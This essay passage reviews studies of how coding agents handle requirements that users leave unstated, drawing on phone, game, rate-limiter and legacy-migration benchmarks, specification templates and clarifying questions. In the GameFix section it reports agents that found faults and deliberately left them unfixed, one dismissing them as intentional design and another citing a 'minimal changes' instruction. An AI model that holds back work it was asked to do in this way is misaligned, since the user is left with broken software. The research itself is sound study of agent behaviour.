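Some designers try to reward more than passing tests. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) lowers the reward for a program that passes its tests if an automatic inspection of its code finds serious security problems. Security is one thing users expect without asking for it. The penalty reflects a concern that tests alone are too weak a signal, but it doesn't show that training on tests makes models leave security out.

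There is better evidence that rewards affect how models deal with gaps in general. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward for asking about the right gaps without asking too many questions. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over between database and software work. A suitable reward can therefore teach a model to ask, but it remains unclear from this result whether earlier rewards had taught it not to.

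Differences between model families also suggest that training is a cause, though they don't show which part of training is responsible. Song and colleagues found that models within the GPT-5.6, Qwen and Gemma families behaved more alike than models did on average. Training one model on another's work changed only part of its behaviour. Test-based rewards may have contributed to these differences, but so may many other choices companies make. For example, Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks.

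Instructions can also have a large effect on how often agents ask questions. In *PersonaCUABench*, agents given a task that involved taking an action asked a question in 78% of cases if the user wanted to review the action first, but in only 16% if the user told them to act. Most of the questions in the first group were requests for confirmation.

An instruction to make minimal changes might similarly discourage an agent from adding a boundary rule, as Yao and colleagues suggested. Such an instruction makes sense in a large project, where an unrequested edit can break somebody else's code, but less so for a new game, which has no existing code to protect. Researchers could test the idea directly by giving agents the same game requests with and without the instruction and counting how many programs keep the ship in view. Until someone does that, and compares models trained with and without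 tests of unstated behaviour, the effects of both the instruction and the training on omissions remain conjecture.

### Knowing a rule and applying it

If an agent doesn't know that players expect the ship to stay visible, it has to get that information from another source, but if it knows this and doesn't use it while writing the program, a reminder may be enough.

Adding the rule to the request tests whether the agent can follow it. Yang and colleagues found a 98.7% success rate for single requirements, which suggests that inability explains few omissions, at least in the tasks they used. This test can't show whether the model already knew about the requirement, because the prompt supplies it.

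*SWE-Clar* (2026) comes closer to separating requirements the agent never learned from those it knew but didn't apply properly. A coding agent first questions a simulated client who has the complete requirements. The evaluation then splits into two branches. The agent answers questions about the requirements in one branch and writes the software in the other. It doesn't see the assessment questions in the branch where it writes the software, so they can't remind it of a requirement. If the agent answers a question correctly but its program fails the corresponding test, it had the information and didn't apply it properly. If it also answers the question incorrectly, it probably never had the information.

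That design measures what an agent has learned from a client. To study unstated constraints, researchers could copy the agent right after the original request, then have one copy write the ship game while the other answers questions about it. Asking "What should happen when the ship reaches the edge?" would bring up something the coding agent has to think of unaided, so a sensible answer would show only that the agent has the knowledge when prompted. Asking "What must this game do that the request doesn't mention?" would be a harder test. If agents could answer the first question but not the second, they would have the knowledge but not think of it on their own. If they named the edge in reply to the second question and their programs still let the ship escape, they would be failing to apply what they knew.

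Asking a model how it usually behaves would be a poor substitute for running both copies. Song and colleagues had models describe their own habits, and the descriptions matched what the models most often did for only about half of the behaviours studied.

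## How often do agents meet requirements that users leave unsaid?

The rate depends on which unstated requirements researchers choose to test, so no single percentage answers this question. Benchmarks designed to catch agents out produce lower scores than benchmarks that test for things most programs already do. Researchers have tested this on a simulated phone, in browser games, in a small server component and in business software. Only some of their results distinguish requirements the agent overlooked from those it knew about but coded wrongly.

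### Requests to a simulated phone

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 requests to an assistant that operates an iPhone. Like a coding agent, the assistant gets short requests from users who expect more than they state, though these aren't mainly coding tasks.

The phone is simulated. A text file lists its apps and settings, their current state and the available actions, and a language model (Claude Opus 4.5) determines the effect of each action. The agent sees the request and the available actions, but has to use an action to check the current state of any app or setting. It can't ask the user questions. When it finishes, GPT-5.2 checks its actions and the final state of the phone against criteria that the agent never saw.

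In one scenario, the user wants to listen to a podcast with a colleague by sharing the colleague's AirPods, one earbud each. Connecting the AirPods is not enough. The phone plays stereo sound, so each person would hear only one of the two channels. The balance is also set to 0.85, where 0.5 is the centre and 1 is fully right, so the left earbud would be quieter. The agent therefore has to do four things:

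1. connect the colleague's AirPods
2. switch on mono audio, which mixes both channels into each earbud
3. set the balance between 0.45 and 0.55
4. leave the podcast playing, although switching to mono pauses it

GPT-5 did all four in a January 2026 run. It found the skewed balance by reading the audio settings before changing them. Across 11 model configurations, 89% switched on mono audio, but only 11% also centred the balance.

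A scenario counts as passed only if the agent meets all its criteria. Some of the results were:

| Model | Scenarios passed | Average share of criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-pro | 48.3% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5 | 44.9% | 71.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.5% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.5% | 67.3% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 4.9% | 37.8% |

The criteria also cover what the user asked for, such as connecting the AirPods, so the right-hand column doesn't show how often models met unstated requirements alone.

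The pass rates are low partly because of how Sirdeshmukh and Wetter chose the scenarios. One model drafted a scenario and another attempted it. If the attempt succeeded, the first model made the scenario harder and the second tried again, up to a limit. Human reviewers then checked that the hidden expectations were reasonable and that an agent could discover them. The final set includes only scenarios on which at least one leading model scored 70% or less and at least one met every criterion. Because this procedure removes requests that every leading model handles well, the 48.3% figure is useful for comparing models on difficult cases but is weak evidence of how often ordinary requests go wrong.

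A newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, has since done slightly better. It ranks first with 53.2% on *Implicit intelligence*, a results page from Labelbox, where both researchers work. But newer models don't always do better. GPT-5 passed more scenarios than GPT-5.1 (20.5%) or GPT-5.2 (33.7%).

It isn't clear how much extra reasoning helps. In the paper, it changed the pass rates of six models by between −3.4 and +1.5 percentage points. Labelbox also describes the effect as mixed, but reports a gain of 18.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the paper reports a loss of half a percentage point for that model.

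The two researchers also examined 156 runs in which an agent met some criteria and could have found the information it needed to meet the rest. Many of these agents acted before checking the situation. In one scenario, a user wants captions during a lecture, and most agents turned them on in the phone's settings. Gemini 3 Flash checked first and found that the sound was playing through an Apple TV, which had its own caption settings. In another scenario, 68% of agents archived old documents without checking their review status, including files still awaiting legal review. The researchers selected these failures because several models shared them, so the figures are weaker evidence of how often agents fail than of how they fail.

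An agent writing the ship game has no existing settings to check. The closest equivalent is to run the game and hold down an arrow key.

### Hidden criteria for games

*GameXpert-Bench* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on building, repairing and improving browser games. The improvement part, GameOpt, has 17 games and 102 requests. An agent receives a playable game and six requests, one after another. After the sixth, a judge compares the finished game with a hidden list of criteria for each request.

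One of the games is *Hero Arena*, in which the player fights waves of monsters. The third request asks only for suitable sound effects for button presses, ranged weapons, two kinds of melee attack and exploding shells. The hidden list has seven criteria:

| Criterion | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Buttons click when pressed, including those on the start screen | a later report from the user |
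| Ranged weapons make a sound when fired | the request |
| Melee swings and thrusts sound different from each other | the request |
| Exploding shells make a sound | the request |
| Each of these events leads to code that actually produces sound | a later report from the user |
| Rapidly repeated sounds have a limit on how often they play | a difference between two versions of the original game |
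| Sounds that the game already had still work | general engineering practice |

Almost any user would expect the agent to meet the last criterion. The limit on repeated sounds is less obvious. If a weapon fires continuously and every shot starts a new sound, the sounds overlap and become loud and unpleasant. A request for another game in the benchmark includes a complaint about the same problem, which happens when a car smashes through a row of objects. However, a model wrote some of the benchmark's requests, so the complaint may not have come from a player. The stricter fairness rules for hidden tests would probably exclude the limit, since the agent had no clear way of knowing about it.

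Across all 102 requests, 392 criteria capture what the user asked for, 212 check edge cases and how well new features fit into the game, and 97 check that earlier features still work. Chen and colleagues don't report separate scores for these groups. The overall scores aren't pass rates either, because harder criteria count for more. If p is the share of judgments in which models met a criterion, its weight is

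w = p(1 − p)²

A criterion that models met 90% of the time has a weight of 0.009, while one they met a third of the time has a weight of about 0.148, 16 times as much. Criteria that all or none of the models met have no weight. The judge also deducts points for damage to existing features. Of the 15 models, Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 93.96, and Seed-2.1-Pro scored lowest, at 35.89. The median was 74.24.

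Claude Opus 5 almost certainly limited the repeated sounds in *Hero Arena*, unless no model did. The benchmark puts the sound request under art, and the model's published score in that category was 100.0. The judge looked only at the final game, so the model may have added the limit while working on a later request. Even so, the strongest models seem to supply at least some things that users don't ask for.

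#### Games built from scratch

In GameGen, the part about building games, agents start from a written brief and an empty folder. To set the criteria, a model lists the events it finds in all the finished games, and human annotators sort them into core and bonus events, partly by how many models included them. For the number puzzle *2048*, the core events include a working restart button and a high score that survives reloading the page, neither of which is in the brief.

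On average, the 15 models scored 77.5 out of 100 on core events and 46.1 on bonus events. But behaviour that most models include is more likely to count as core, so the core score is high partly because of how core events are chosen. The list of events is also drawn from the models' games, so if all 15 models let a ship fly off the screen, "the ship stays in view" would be a criterion only if a human annotator thought of it. A2Z GameSpec-Bench, another game benchmark, states all its requirements, so it doesn't measure whether agents meet unstated ones.

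GameGen provides a rough measure of one unstated expectation, that menus, buttons and text should fit on the screen without covering each other. Chen and colleagues searched the evaluation reports for words such as "overlap", "overflow" and "off-screen". They found evidence of a layout problem in 221 of 1,455 games (15.2%), ranging from 7.2% for Claude Fable 5 to 22.7% for Seed-2.1-Pro. A keyword search can miss problems or match sentences that don't describe one, but the result suggests that agents usually meet this expectation. The measure covers only the interface, not whether the player's character can leave the screen.

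#### Faults that nobody listed

GameFix, the repair part, comes closest to comparing stated requirements with unstated ones. Chen and colleagues put between 19 and 27 faults into each of 50 working game levels and gave every level to the agents twice. In one prompt, they listed all the faults. In the other, they mentioned only matters of taste or presentation and told the agent that other strange behaviour remained, so it had to discover faults such as reversed controls or an impassable obstacle itself. They checked the repairs with the same automatic tests both times.

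With the shorter prompt, the share of faults repaired fell by 7.6 percentage points for Claude Opus 5, 17.9 points for Claude Opus 4.8, and 32.8 points for Hy3, a Tencent model. The drop for the hidden faults alone was probably larger, because these averages include faults that both prompts described. Stronger models generally had smaller drops, and this pattern was more regular than on the simulated phone.

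Some agents found faults and deliberately left them unfixed. Claude Opus 4.8 dismissed some faults as intentional design, and in one example its score fell from 100 to 59.3. GLM 5.2 noticed that part of the enemy system didn't work but decided that repairing it went beyond "minimal changes", and its score fell from 100 to 26.9. Yao and colleagues had warned that agents may recognize an implicit requirement and still skip it, as happened in these runs.

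But repairing a game is different from writing one. The agents in GameFix knew that something was wrong, and the faulty code was there to find. An agent that has just finished writing the ship game doesn't know that anything is wrong, and there is no faulty code for it to find.

### A rate limiter with no rule for negative costs

The same kind of gap occurs in code with no visual interface. *Use agents to expose interface ambiguity*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, describes what happened when six agents wrote a rate limiter, which prevents a client from using a service too heavily.

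This limiter gives each client a balance of tokens. If the balance covers the number of tokens a request needs, the limiter allows the request and subtracts that number. Otherwise it refuses the request, subtracts nothing and returns a time after which the client can try again. The balance refills steadily up to a maximum, called the capacity. With a capacity of 5 and a refill rate of one token per second, a request that needs 3 tokens reduces a full balance to 2, and three seconds later the balance is back to 5.

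The specification described these rules and named the types of the inputs and outputs, but it didn't say which costs were valid. Two Haiku agents, two Sonnet agents, one Opus agent and one GPT-5.5 agent each wrote a version from the same text. All six versions then processed the same sequence of 22 events, with these results for three unusual costs:

| Cost of the request | What the six versions did | Problem for the calling program |
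|---|---|---|
| 0 | All six allowed it | An invalid request appears to succeed |
| −1 | Five allowed it, and four let the balance rise above the capacity | The limit no longer holds |
| 10, with a capacity of 5 | Five gave a finite time to wait before retrying | The retry can never succeed |

Translating the main rule directly into code shows how this can happen:

```
if tokens >= cost:
    tokens = tokens - cost
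```

If the balance is 5 and the cost is −1, the condition is true and the subtraction raises the balance to 6. A client could give itself any number of tokens by repeating the request. As with the ship that left the screen, no error message appears.

The arithmetic behind the wait in the last row is also correct. The client is 5 tokens short and receives one per second, so the limiter sets a wait of 5 seconds. But the balance is capped at 5, so it is still 5 when the wait ends.

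Some of these three results are clearer mistakes than others. A finite waiting time is wrong under any policy, since waiting doesn't help. A balance above the capacity defeats the purpose of having a capacity, although the specification, read literally, applied the cap only to refills. Allowing a request that uses none of the balance is a reasonable choice. The lecturer would rather reject it, but nobody could have worked that out from the specification, so the first row doesn't show that six agents failed.

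It does show that the repetition Richter and Papadakis found within single models can extend across models from two companies.

Six programs for one task can't establish a general rate. The slides also omit the date, the Claude model versions and any other instructions the agents received besides the specification. If the agents couldn't ask questions, for instance, they had to decide for themselves what to do where the specification was silent.

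### Omissions in business software

*Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (Alves, Politowski and Montandon, 2026) studied a real company's software for managing shopping malls. In April 2026, Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.6, converted 12 of the software's features from Visual Basic 6, a language Microsoft has abandoned, to C#. The agent worked on each feature once, without human feedback.

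One of the researchers, who maintains the old system, listed 160 business rules and 171 database operations in the original code, then checked which of them the new version reproduced. The agent carried over 231 of the 331 (70%). The rate was 92% for simple features, 81% for medium ones and 47% for the two most complex. A second engineer checked the business rules independently and agreed with him on 149 of the 160.

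Of the 100 items that weren't preserved, the researchers classified only six as bad implementations. The other 94 were omissions: database operations, rules, connections to other modules, or entire supporting functions such as reports and data imports. In one feature, the old program saved a purchase request and could then email its approvers, but the new program saved the request and never sent the email.

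Alves and colleagues observed that the agent usually kept explicit rules, such as a check written directly into the main code, and overlooked implicit ones. The implicit rules depended on optional parameters, stored settings or conditions attached to a form. For example, the form that listed brands loaded only records with an ID above zero, which filtered out invalid entries, but the agent left that condition out.

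"Implicit" has a different meaning here than it did for the ship game. The agent had all the old code and had to reproduce its behavior, so it needed to find these rules rather than guess them. The paper also doesn't give separate success rates for explicit and implicit rules. Many of the overlooked rules were in different files from the main logic, so the agent may have missed them because the code was scattered, not because the rules were implicit. The study shows that agents can overlook constraints even when the information is available, but it doesn't measure how well they infer constraints that are missing from it.

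DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, collected failures from a wider range of software. The team built more than 15 applications with five coding tools, tested as of November 2025, and sorted hundreds of failures into nine patterns. In one pattern, the program hides errors from the user. Most people would expect an error message, though few would think to ask for one. When a journal app failed to summarize an entry, for example, it recorded the error where only a developer would look and left the word "Generating…" on the screen.

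Other patterns in the catalogue are failures to carry out stated instructions. For a shopping app, the user specified 10% off orders over $40, but the agent applied the discount only to individual items over $40. A customer buying two $30 items would pay $60 instead of $54. The lab doesn't say how common each pattern was, and coding tools have changed since 2025, so the catalogue is more useful as a list of things to check than as a measure of how often agents fail.

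Even large benchmarks can mix failures caused by missing requirements with those caused by weak implementation. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) had six models build software from vague requests, with a simulated user available to answer questions. The best model's overall rate was 38.2%, but according to the paper, this result alone can't separate the two kinds of failure. GPT-5.5 recovered more of the missing constraints than Claude Opus 4.8 but scored one point lower overall.

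### What agents usually supply

The most consistent finding across the studies is that agents usually provide the main behaviour of a feature but are more likely to miss a rule that matters only under some further condition. Most agents on the simulated phone switched on mono audio but didn't notice the skewed balance. Most of the rate limiters mishandled a negative cost, and the rewritten purchasing software saved requests without notifying the people who had to approve them. Yang and colleagues likewise found that models were worst at guessing conditional requirements.

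Agents also tend to include features that are standard for a type of program, such as the restart button in *2048*. The evidence for this is weaker because Chen and colleagues decided which features were essential partly based on what the models tended to do.

Findings differ more on how well agents protect what already exists. Phone agents failed to plan for undoing a temporary change in 64% of the relevant cases. In the game benchmark, the leading agents often kept requested features working through six rounds of changes, but were less consistent about preserving the basic game. The phone agents had to infer that a change was temporary, which may be harder than noticing that a feature has stopped working.

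The edge of the screen could belong to either of the first two groups, because boundary rules are conventional in games but matter only when the player reaches the boundary. One game in GameOpt, a street racer that a user had made with a coding agent, lacked such a rule. Its car could drive through walls, and the second request was to prevent this. None of these studies counted how often the player's character can leave the screen in a newly built game. Someone could count this in the GameGen games by holding each arrow key for ten seconds in every game with a character to steer.

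## Do fuller specifications or clarifying questions prevent the omissions?

Fuller specifications and clarifying questions both reduce omissions, but in most experiments a large share remained. Someone has to think of a missing constraint before it can be specified or asked about, and agents also leave out some requirements they were given when they write the program. The most direct evidence on fuller specifications comes from an experiment at York University.

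### Writing the constraints down first

Onagh and Nayebi had 72 people write a Python function with the free version of ChatGPT, using the model GPT-4o. All of them had taken a course in requirements engineering within the previous five years. Each person worked on one of two tasks and belonged to one of three groups of 24, which differed in what they had to write before starting on the code:

- The first group wrote no specification and prompted the model as they liked.
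- The second group filled in a short template with six headings: goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions.
- The third group filled in a long template with nine headings: goal, inputs, outputs, functional requirements, constraints, invariants, negative requirements, edge cases and tie-breaking rules (which of several valid results the program should prefer).

One task was to write a function that takes a list of the day's events and the length of a meeting, and returns the possible start times. According to the description, a slot should respect "typical working hours" and not conflict with existing events, and the function should return an empty list if no slot is suitable. The description doesn't specify when working hours begin and end, how far apart start times should be, or whether one meeting may start as soon as another ends.

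Participants had to write at least five tests of their own and confirm that their program passed them. The researchers then ran 33 hidden tests on each program, and sorted those tests by the kind of mistake they were meant to catch:

| | No specification | Short template | Long template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of hidden tests failed, out of 33 | 21.54 | 19.67 | 11.38 |
| Programs that passed all 33 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
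| Failure rate, invariant violations | 92.71% | 85.42% | 31.46% |
| Failure rate, constraint omissions | 76.49% | 71.06% | 51.36% |
| Failure rate, unsupported assumptions | 58.33% | 49.54% | 23.61% |
| Failure rate, edge cases | 48.15% | 47.92% | 31.02% |
| Failure rate, tie-breaking | 8.33% | 0% | 0% |

The short template reduced failures by 8.7% and the long one by 47.2%. Invariant violations fell by two thirds, but constraint omissions by only one third. People who had studied requirements and were given a heading for constraints still ended up with programs that failed half of the tests for missing constraints.

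Such a failure can arise at three steps. The participant may not think of the constraint, may write it in the template but leave it out of the prompt, or may include it in the prompt and have the model ignore it. Onagh and Nayebi measured the second step with an automatic classifier, which agreed with human labels about 75% of the time. In their prompts, participants with the long template mentioned 60% of what they had specified, and those with the short one mentioned 45%. Participants who carried over more of their specification also had fewer failures (14.06 against 19.46), but the difference was not statistically significant. A coding agent that reads the whole document would avoid losing constraints at the second step.

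### How much the experiment proves

If the templates made no difference, differences this large between the groups would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand experiments. A second analysis, which adjusted for the task, produced a similar estimate with much more uncertainty. In that analysis, failures with the long template were 48% of the number without a specification (95% confidence interval 24% to 93%, p = 0.029). The Holm correction, which raises p-values because a study that makes many comparisons is more likely to find a significant result by chance, increased this p-value to 0.205, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. The long template probably helped, but the 47.2% figure is too uncertain to rely on.

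The hidden tests are another weakness. The researchers based them on the task description and on "plausible domain rules", which the participants never saw. If a participant specified working hours from 8:00 to 18:00 and the tests assumed 9:00 to 17:00, the program would fail even if it followed its specification exactly. This may be one reason only one program in 72 passed every test. All three groups faced the same tests, so unfair tests alone don't explain the difference between the groups. However, participants who spent longer thinking about possible rules may have guessed more of the researchers' rules.

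The planning and reflection that go into writing a specification may also matter more than the document. Onagh and Nayebi acknowledge that they measured the combined effect of this work and the finished text. They checked whether the third group had simply prompted the model more, but the number and length of prompts didn't account for the result.

It is also unclear which headings helped. Programs with invariants in their specification had 2.62 times the odds of passing a hidden test, as did programs with negative requirements in theirs. But only the long template asks for either, so both figures may largely reflect the difference between the groups. Acceptance criteria were associated with worse results, possibly because that heading appears only in the short template.

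The participants used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, through a chat window. A current coding agent might supply more of the missing rules without being asked, which would leave less for a template to add. It might also follow a long specification more reliably, which would make the template more useful.

#### Confidence in the finished program

Participants also predicted, on a five-point scale, how well their programs would do on the hidden tests. Those without a specification overestimated their pass rate by about 23 percentage points, those with the short template overestimated it by about 6, and those with the long template underestimated it by about 22.

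Onagh and Nayebi describe this as better calibration, but participants with the long template were underconfident by almost as much as those with no template were overconfident. Underconfidence is still safer, because someone who doubts a program is more likely to check it. The overconfident group had also written tests, which their programs passed. If they had overlooked a constraint when prompting the model, they may well have overlooked it again when writing the tests.

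The researchers then added a requirement, such as a rule that Friday meetings must not start after 15:00. Eight of the 72 revised programs failed tests they had previously passed, four from the long-template group and two from each of the others. These numbers are too small for a firm conclusion, but they illustrate that a detailed specification needs upkeep, since a new rule may affect several old ones.

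### What agents do with more information

*ICAE-Bench* varies the specification given to coding agents that build whole projects. Its 480 tasks come from existing open-source projects in 12 programming languages. For each project, a model wrote a detailed requirements document and then reduced it to a vague request in the style of a non-technical manager. The documents average 6,764 tokens and the requests 276.

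In the default setting, the agent sees only the vague request and may ask a simulated user up to 16 questions. The simulated user is another model, which has stored answers for the information that the request leaves out. It covers at most three points in a reply and gives a stock response when a question matches none of the stored answers. With this arrangement, the six models got the following results:

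| Model | Missing constraints recovered by asking | Hidden and example tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.6% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.7% | 37.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 27.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 63.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.7% | 21.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 44.3% | 0.8% |

The two models that recovered the most constraints also wrote the best programs, but the two rankings match less closely among the other models. Every model passed more of the example tests, which it could get by asking, than of the extra tests for boundary values and other unusual situations. Claude Opus 4.8's pass rates were 48.5% on the example tests and 35.5% on the extra tests.

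To find out how much of the difficulty came from missing information, the designers gave agents five versions of the request on 50 of the smaller projects. The first was the vague request, the second restored some of the missing points, the third kept most of the original document, and the fourth was the complete document. The fifth was the vague request with every stored answer attached.

Four of the six models, all but Gemini 3.1 Pro and MiniMax-M2.5, did best with the complete document, and scores did not always rise as the request became more detailed. Those four models did worse when given the vague request with all the answers attached, even though nothing recoverable was missing. The agents apparently had trouble using requirements scattered over many short answers. Answering an agent's questions one at a time may therefore produce a worse program than putting the same information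 into an organized document.

#### More answers, but not always better programs

Several further tests on the 50 projects also show recovered constraints going to waste. The designers gave GLM-5.1 different limits on the number of questions:

| Questions allowed | Tests passed | Missing constraints recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 22.9% | 57.9% |
| 16 | 37.4% | 63.8% |
| 24 | 34.4% | 71.4% |

Going from 8 questions to 16 helped considerably. Going from 16 to 24 recovered more constraints, but the program scored three points lower, which may be chance because the result comes from one model on 50 projects. The choice of model for the simulated user had a larger effect. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answering the questions, the same agent recovered 75.2% of the constraints but passed only 27.4% of the tests.

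Results also depend on the coding tool that runs the model. GPT-5.5 recovered slightly more constraints in OpenHands than in Claude Code but passed fewer tests (31.5% versus 53.3%).

The largest gain came from giving the agent information it could already have obtained by asking. When the designers put ready-to-run example tests in GLM-5.1's working folder, its pass rate rose from 37.4% to 61.8%, although it recovered slightly fewer constraints. Some of those examples count towards the score, but the pass rate also rose on tests that weren't among them, probably because the agent could run its program, see a wrong result and correct it.

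For the ship game, such an example could simulate holding the right arrow key for 84 frames and require x to be 760. The original program would give 800, so an agent that ran the test would find the problem even if it had skipped the rule in a long document. But somebody would still have to think of holding the key for that long.

These scores also reflect ordinary coding mistakes, and the simulated user is less helpful than many clients would be. It is instructed to reject vague questions and never volunteer a hint, whereas a person might mention an important rule without being asked exactly the right question.

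### What questions gain and what they cost

Richter and Papadakis measured the effect of questions on much smaller tasks. In their simulated conversations, where GPT-4.1-mini asked a question only if its programs differed, another model that knew the intended program answered. GPT-4.1-mini then started again with the updated description. The success rates were:

| Tasks | Altered description | After questions | Original description |
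|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 36.4% | 51.3% | 75.8% |
| MBPP, incomplete | 32.7% | 51.3% | 75.8% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 11.2% | 13.8% | 75.8% |
| HumanEval, underspecified | 71.4% | 82.9% | 84.1% |
| LiveCodeBench, underspecified | 25.2% | 26.4% | 28.1% |

On the incomplete MBPP tasks, clarifying questions recovered 18.6 of the 43.1 percentage points lost by removing information, or about 43%. They recovered nearly all of the loss on HumanEval, whose descriptions also include example inputs and outputs. When the requirements contradicted each other, they recovered almost none of it.

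The user has to answer only a few questions, never more than five in a conversation about an incomplete task. On the ambiguous tasks, the first question raised the success rate to 46.8%, and about three more questions produced the rest of the gain. Most of the burden is computation, because the model writes up to ten programs before deciding whether to ask anything.

The method stops when all the programs agree, and on 48.7% of the incomplete tasks they agreed on a wrong answer. The questions never cover a mistake that all the programs share, so a user can answer every one perfectly and still receive a wrong program.

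#### Goals and constraints

Clarifying questions also seem to help more with unclear goals than with missing constraints. *AM-Bench* (2026) tests agents on underspecified tasks and estimates how much they would gain from receiving the information they asked for. When the goal was unclear, the estimated success rate rose by 15.3 percentage points. The estimated improvement in constraint violations was much smaller. Both estimates are based on how agents performed with complete instructions, so the agents may not have actually received answers to their questions.

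The difference is plausible for software. An agent can hardly start without noticing that it doesn't know whether the user wants a ship game or a card game, but it can write the entire game without noticing that it lacks a rule for the edge of the screen.

#### How many questions are worth asking

Each question also takes the user time to answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes Clariti, a model trained to question users about underspecified software tasks. It asks all its questions before the work begins. The training rewarded questions that were relevant to the task and that a user could answer. The score with Clariti was 36.80%, about the same as with GPT-5, but Clariti asked an average of 3.0 questions per task, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5.

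Asking more questions often didn't improve the results and sometimes made them worse. Answering them took up the user's time, and irrelevant or unusable answers gave the agent more text to sort through. The limit on questions in *ICAE-Bench* had a similar effect, although the agents there were building much larger programs and needed more answers.

In the main *ICAE-Bench* experiment, agents asked an average of 11 to 15 questions per project, and a fifth to just over a quarter of these received the stock response. A company commissioning a large program might accept that many questions, but someone who wants a ship game probably wouldn't.

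All these experiments use simulated users, who have the answers ready. In *SWE-Clar*, a second model also checks each of the simulated client's replies for accuracy and completeness before the agent sees it. Real users may misunderstand a question, contradict themselves or not know what they want, so the measured gains may be somewhat higher than real users would get. But a real user can also make a decision when a question comes up, so an agent can ask about things the user hasn't yet decided.

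### Letting a model complete the description

Some systems try to repair the description automatically, without asking the user. Richter and Papadakis describe one of them, SpecFix, which compares several programs written from the same description and uses their differences to find and repair the passages that caused them. Like the questions, it misses any gap that all the programs fill in the same way. When the programs do differ, a repair made without the user's help may settle on a rule the user didn't want.

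*iReDev* (Jin, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses models to produce an entire requirements document from a rough request. Six agents act as interviewer, end user, deployer, analyst, archivist and reviewer, and people can correct the results along the way. The interviewer agent asks questions as a requirements engineer would, and the end user agent answers as someone who will use the program.

On 10 software systems, the method produced better requirements documents than earlier methods, but Jin and colleagues evaluated only the documents, not programs built from them. A well-organized document can still omit an essential rule, and the *ICAE-Bench* results suggest that the program may not implement even a recovered rule.

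There is also some evidence that agents are weakest at constraints when they plan their own work. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compares the information agents gather before changing a program with a checked list of what they should have established. These were the average results for three coding agents, each running six models:

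| Information in the plan | Claude Code | Codex | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to make the change | 79.7% | 65.6% | 43.8% |
| How to make it | 64.5% | 49.0% | 31.1% |
| Constraints, and how to check the result | 41.6% | 37.1% | 24.8% |

All three were better at finding the right place in the code than at working out what the change must not break or how to test it. Those tasks involved existing software, where the agents could look for the answers. A new game gives an agent less information to consult, so if the agent that writes the program also writes a specification first, the specification may have the same gaps as the program.

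### When leaving something out helps

More detail can also make a program worse. Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, altered programming problems from HumanEval and LiveCodeBench by deleting one stated constraint, replacing precise words with vaguer ones, or adding typographical errors. They gave the original and altered problems to ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.

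On HumanEval, 40 programs changed from wrong to right for every 100 that changed from right to wrong. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 99 to 100, so the changes had almost no overall effect.

In one of the examples that improved, the program must find the shortest distance a traveller can cover to visit every city in a network of roads. The shortest route uses each road twice, except for the roads on the longest path between two cities, which it uses once. In the sample, the roads total 9 in length and the longest path is 7, so the answer is 2 × 9 − 7 = 11.

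With the original description, the model subtracted the longest single road, of length 4, and got 14. The description included a limit on road length, "1 <= C_i <= 10^9", and a separate warning about very large numbers. When Akli and colleagues deleted the limit, the model found the correct method. They think the limit and the warning led the model to the wrong formula, but one example can't confirm the cause.

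Deleting this limit is different from leaving out a boundary rule. The limit is only a guarantee about the inputs the program will receive, and the correct formula is the same without it. A boundary rule, such as whether a ship should stop at the edge or wrap round, determines what the program has to do.

Other deletions did remove necessary information, but the rest of the description often implied it. One problem asks for the smallest possible sum of an array of "distinct positive" integers in which no two elements add up to k. The altered version leaves out those two words, so taken literally it has no answer, because negative numbers could make the sum arbitrarily low. But the description still includes an example with five numbers and k = 4, where the answer is 18. That fits 1 + 2 + 4 + 5 + 6, and a model can infer from it that the numbers must be positive and distinct.

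Akli and colleagues mainly attribute the difference between the two benchmarks to this redundancy. LiveCodeBench problems combine prose, constraints, input formats and several examples, while HumanEval problems are much shorter. The results therefore don't suggest that a one-sentence request works as well as a detailed one. Someone can safely leave out a rule only if another part of the description conveys it.

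The evidence that omissions improve programs is weaker. Gains and losses were nearly equal in number, which would also happen if any change of wording altered which problems a model happened to solve. The 69 LiveCodeBench tasks on which several models consistently improved are better evidence, but Akli and colleagues describe the study as exploratory. Also, according to the automatic judge, only 85% of the deletions on LiveCodeBench removed exactly one requirement and changed nothing else.

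Even so, adding every possible rule to a request isn't a good strategy. Yang and colleagues found that models followed individual requirements less reliably when a prompt contained many of them. For the ship game, one sentence about the edge of the screen and an example that tests it would probably help more than nine headings of routine details.

### Constraints that nobody has thought of

Users can't write down a constraint that hasn't occurred to them. The long template from the York experiment partly helps with this by suggesting places to look. Its heading for edge cases covers "boundary conditions and exceptional scenarios", which might well remind someone of the edge of the screen. But the template has nothing specific to games, so it wouldn't necessarily remind someone making a jumping game to limit how quickly the player can jump again. One of the students at Marling School noticed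 the need for that limit only after building the controls.

A template is more useful to people who know what usually goes wrong in similar programs. The participants at York had studied constraints and invariants, and they still missed many of the hidden rules. The experiment didn't include people without that training, who are the most likely to ask an agent for a whole program in one sentence. They would probably get less out of the same template.

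A clarifying question helps because the user only needs to recognize what matters. Someone who would never have mentioned the edge of the screen can easily answer "Should the ship stop at the edge or come back on the other side?" But the agent then has to think of the question.

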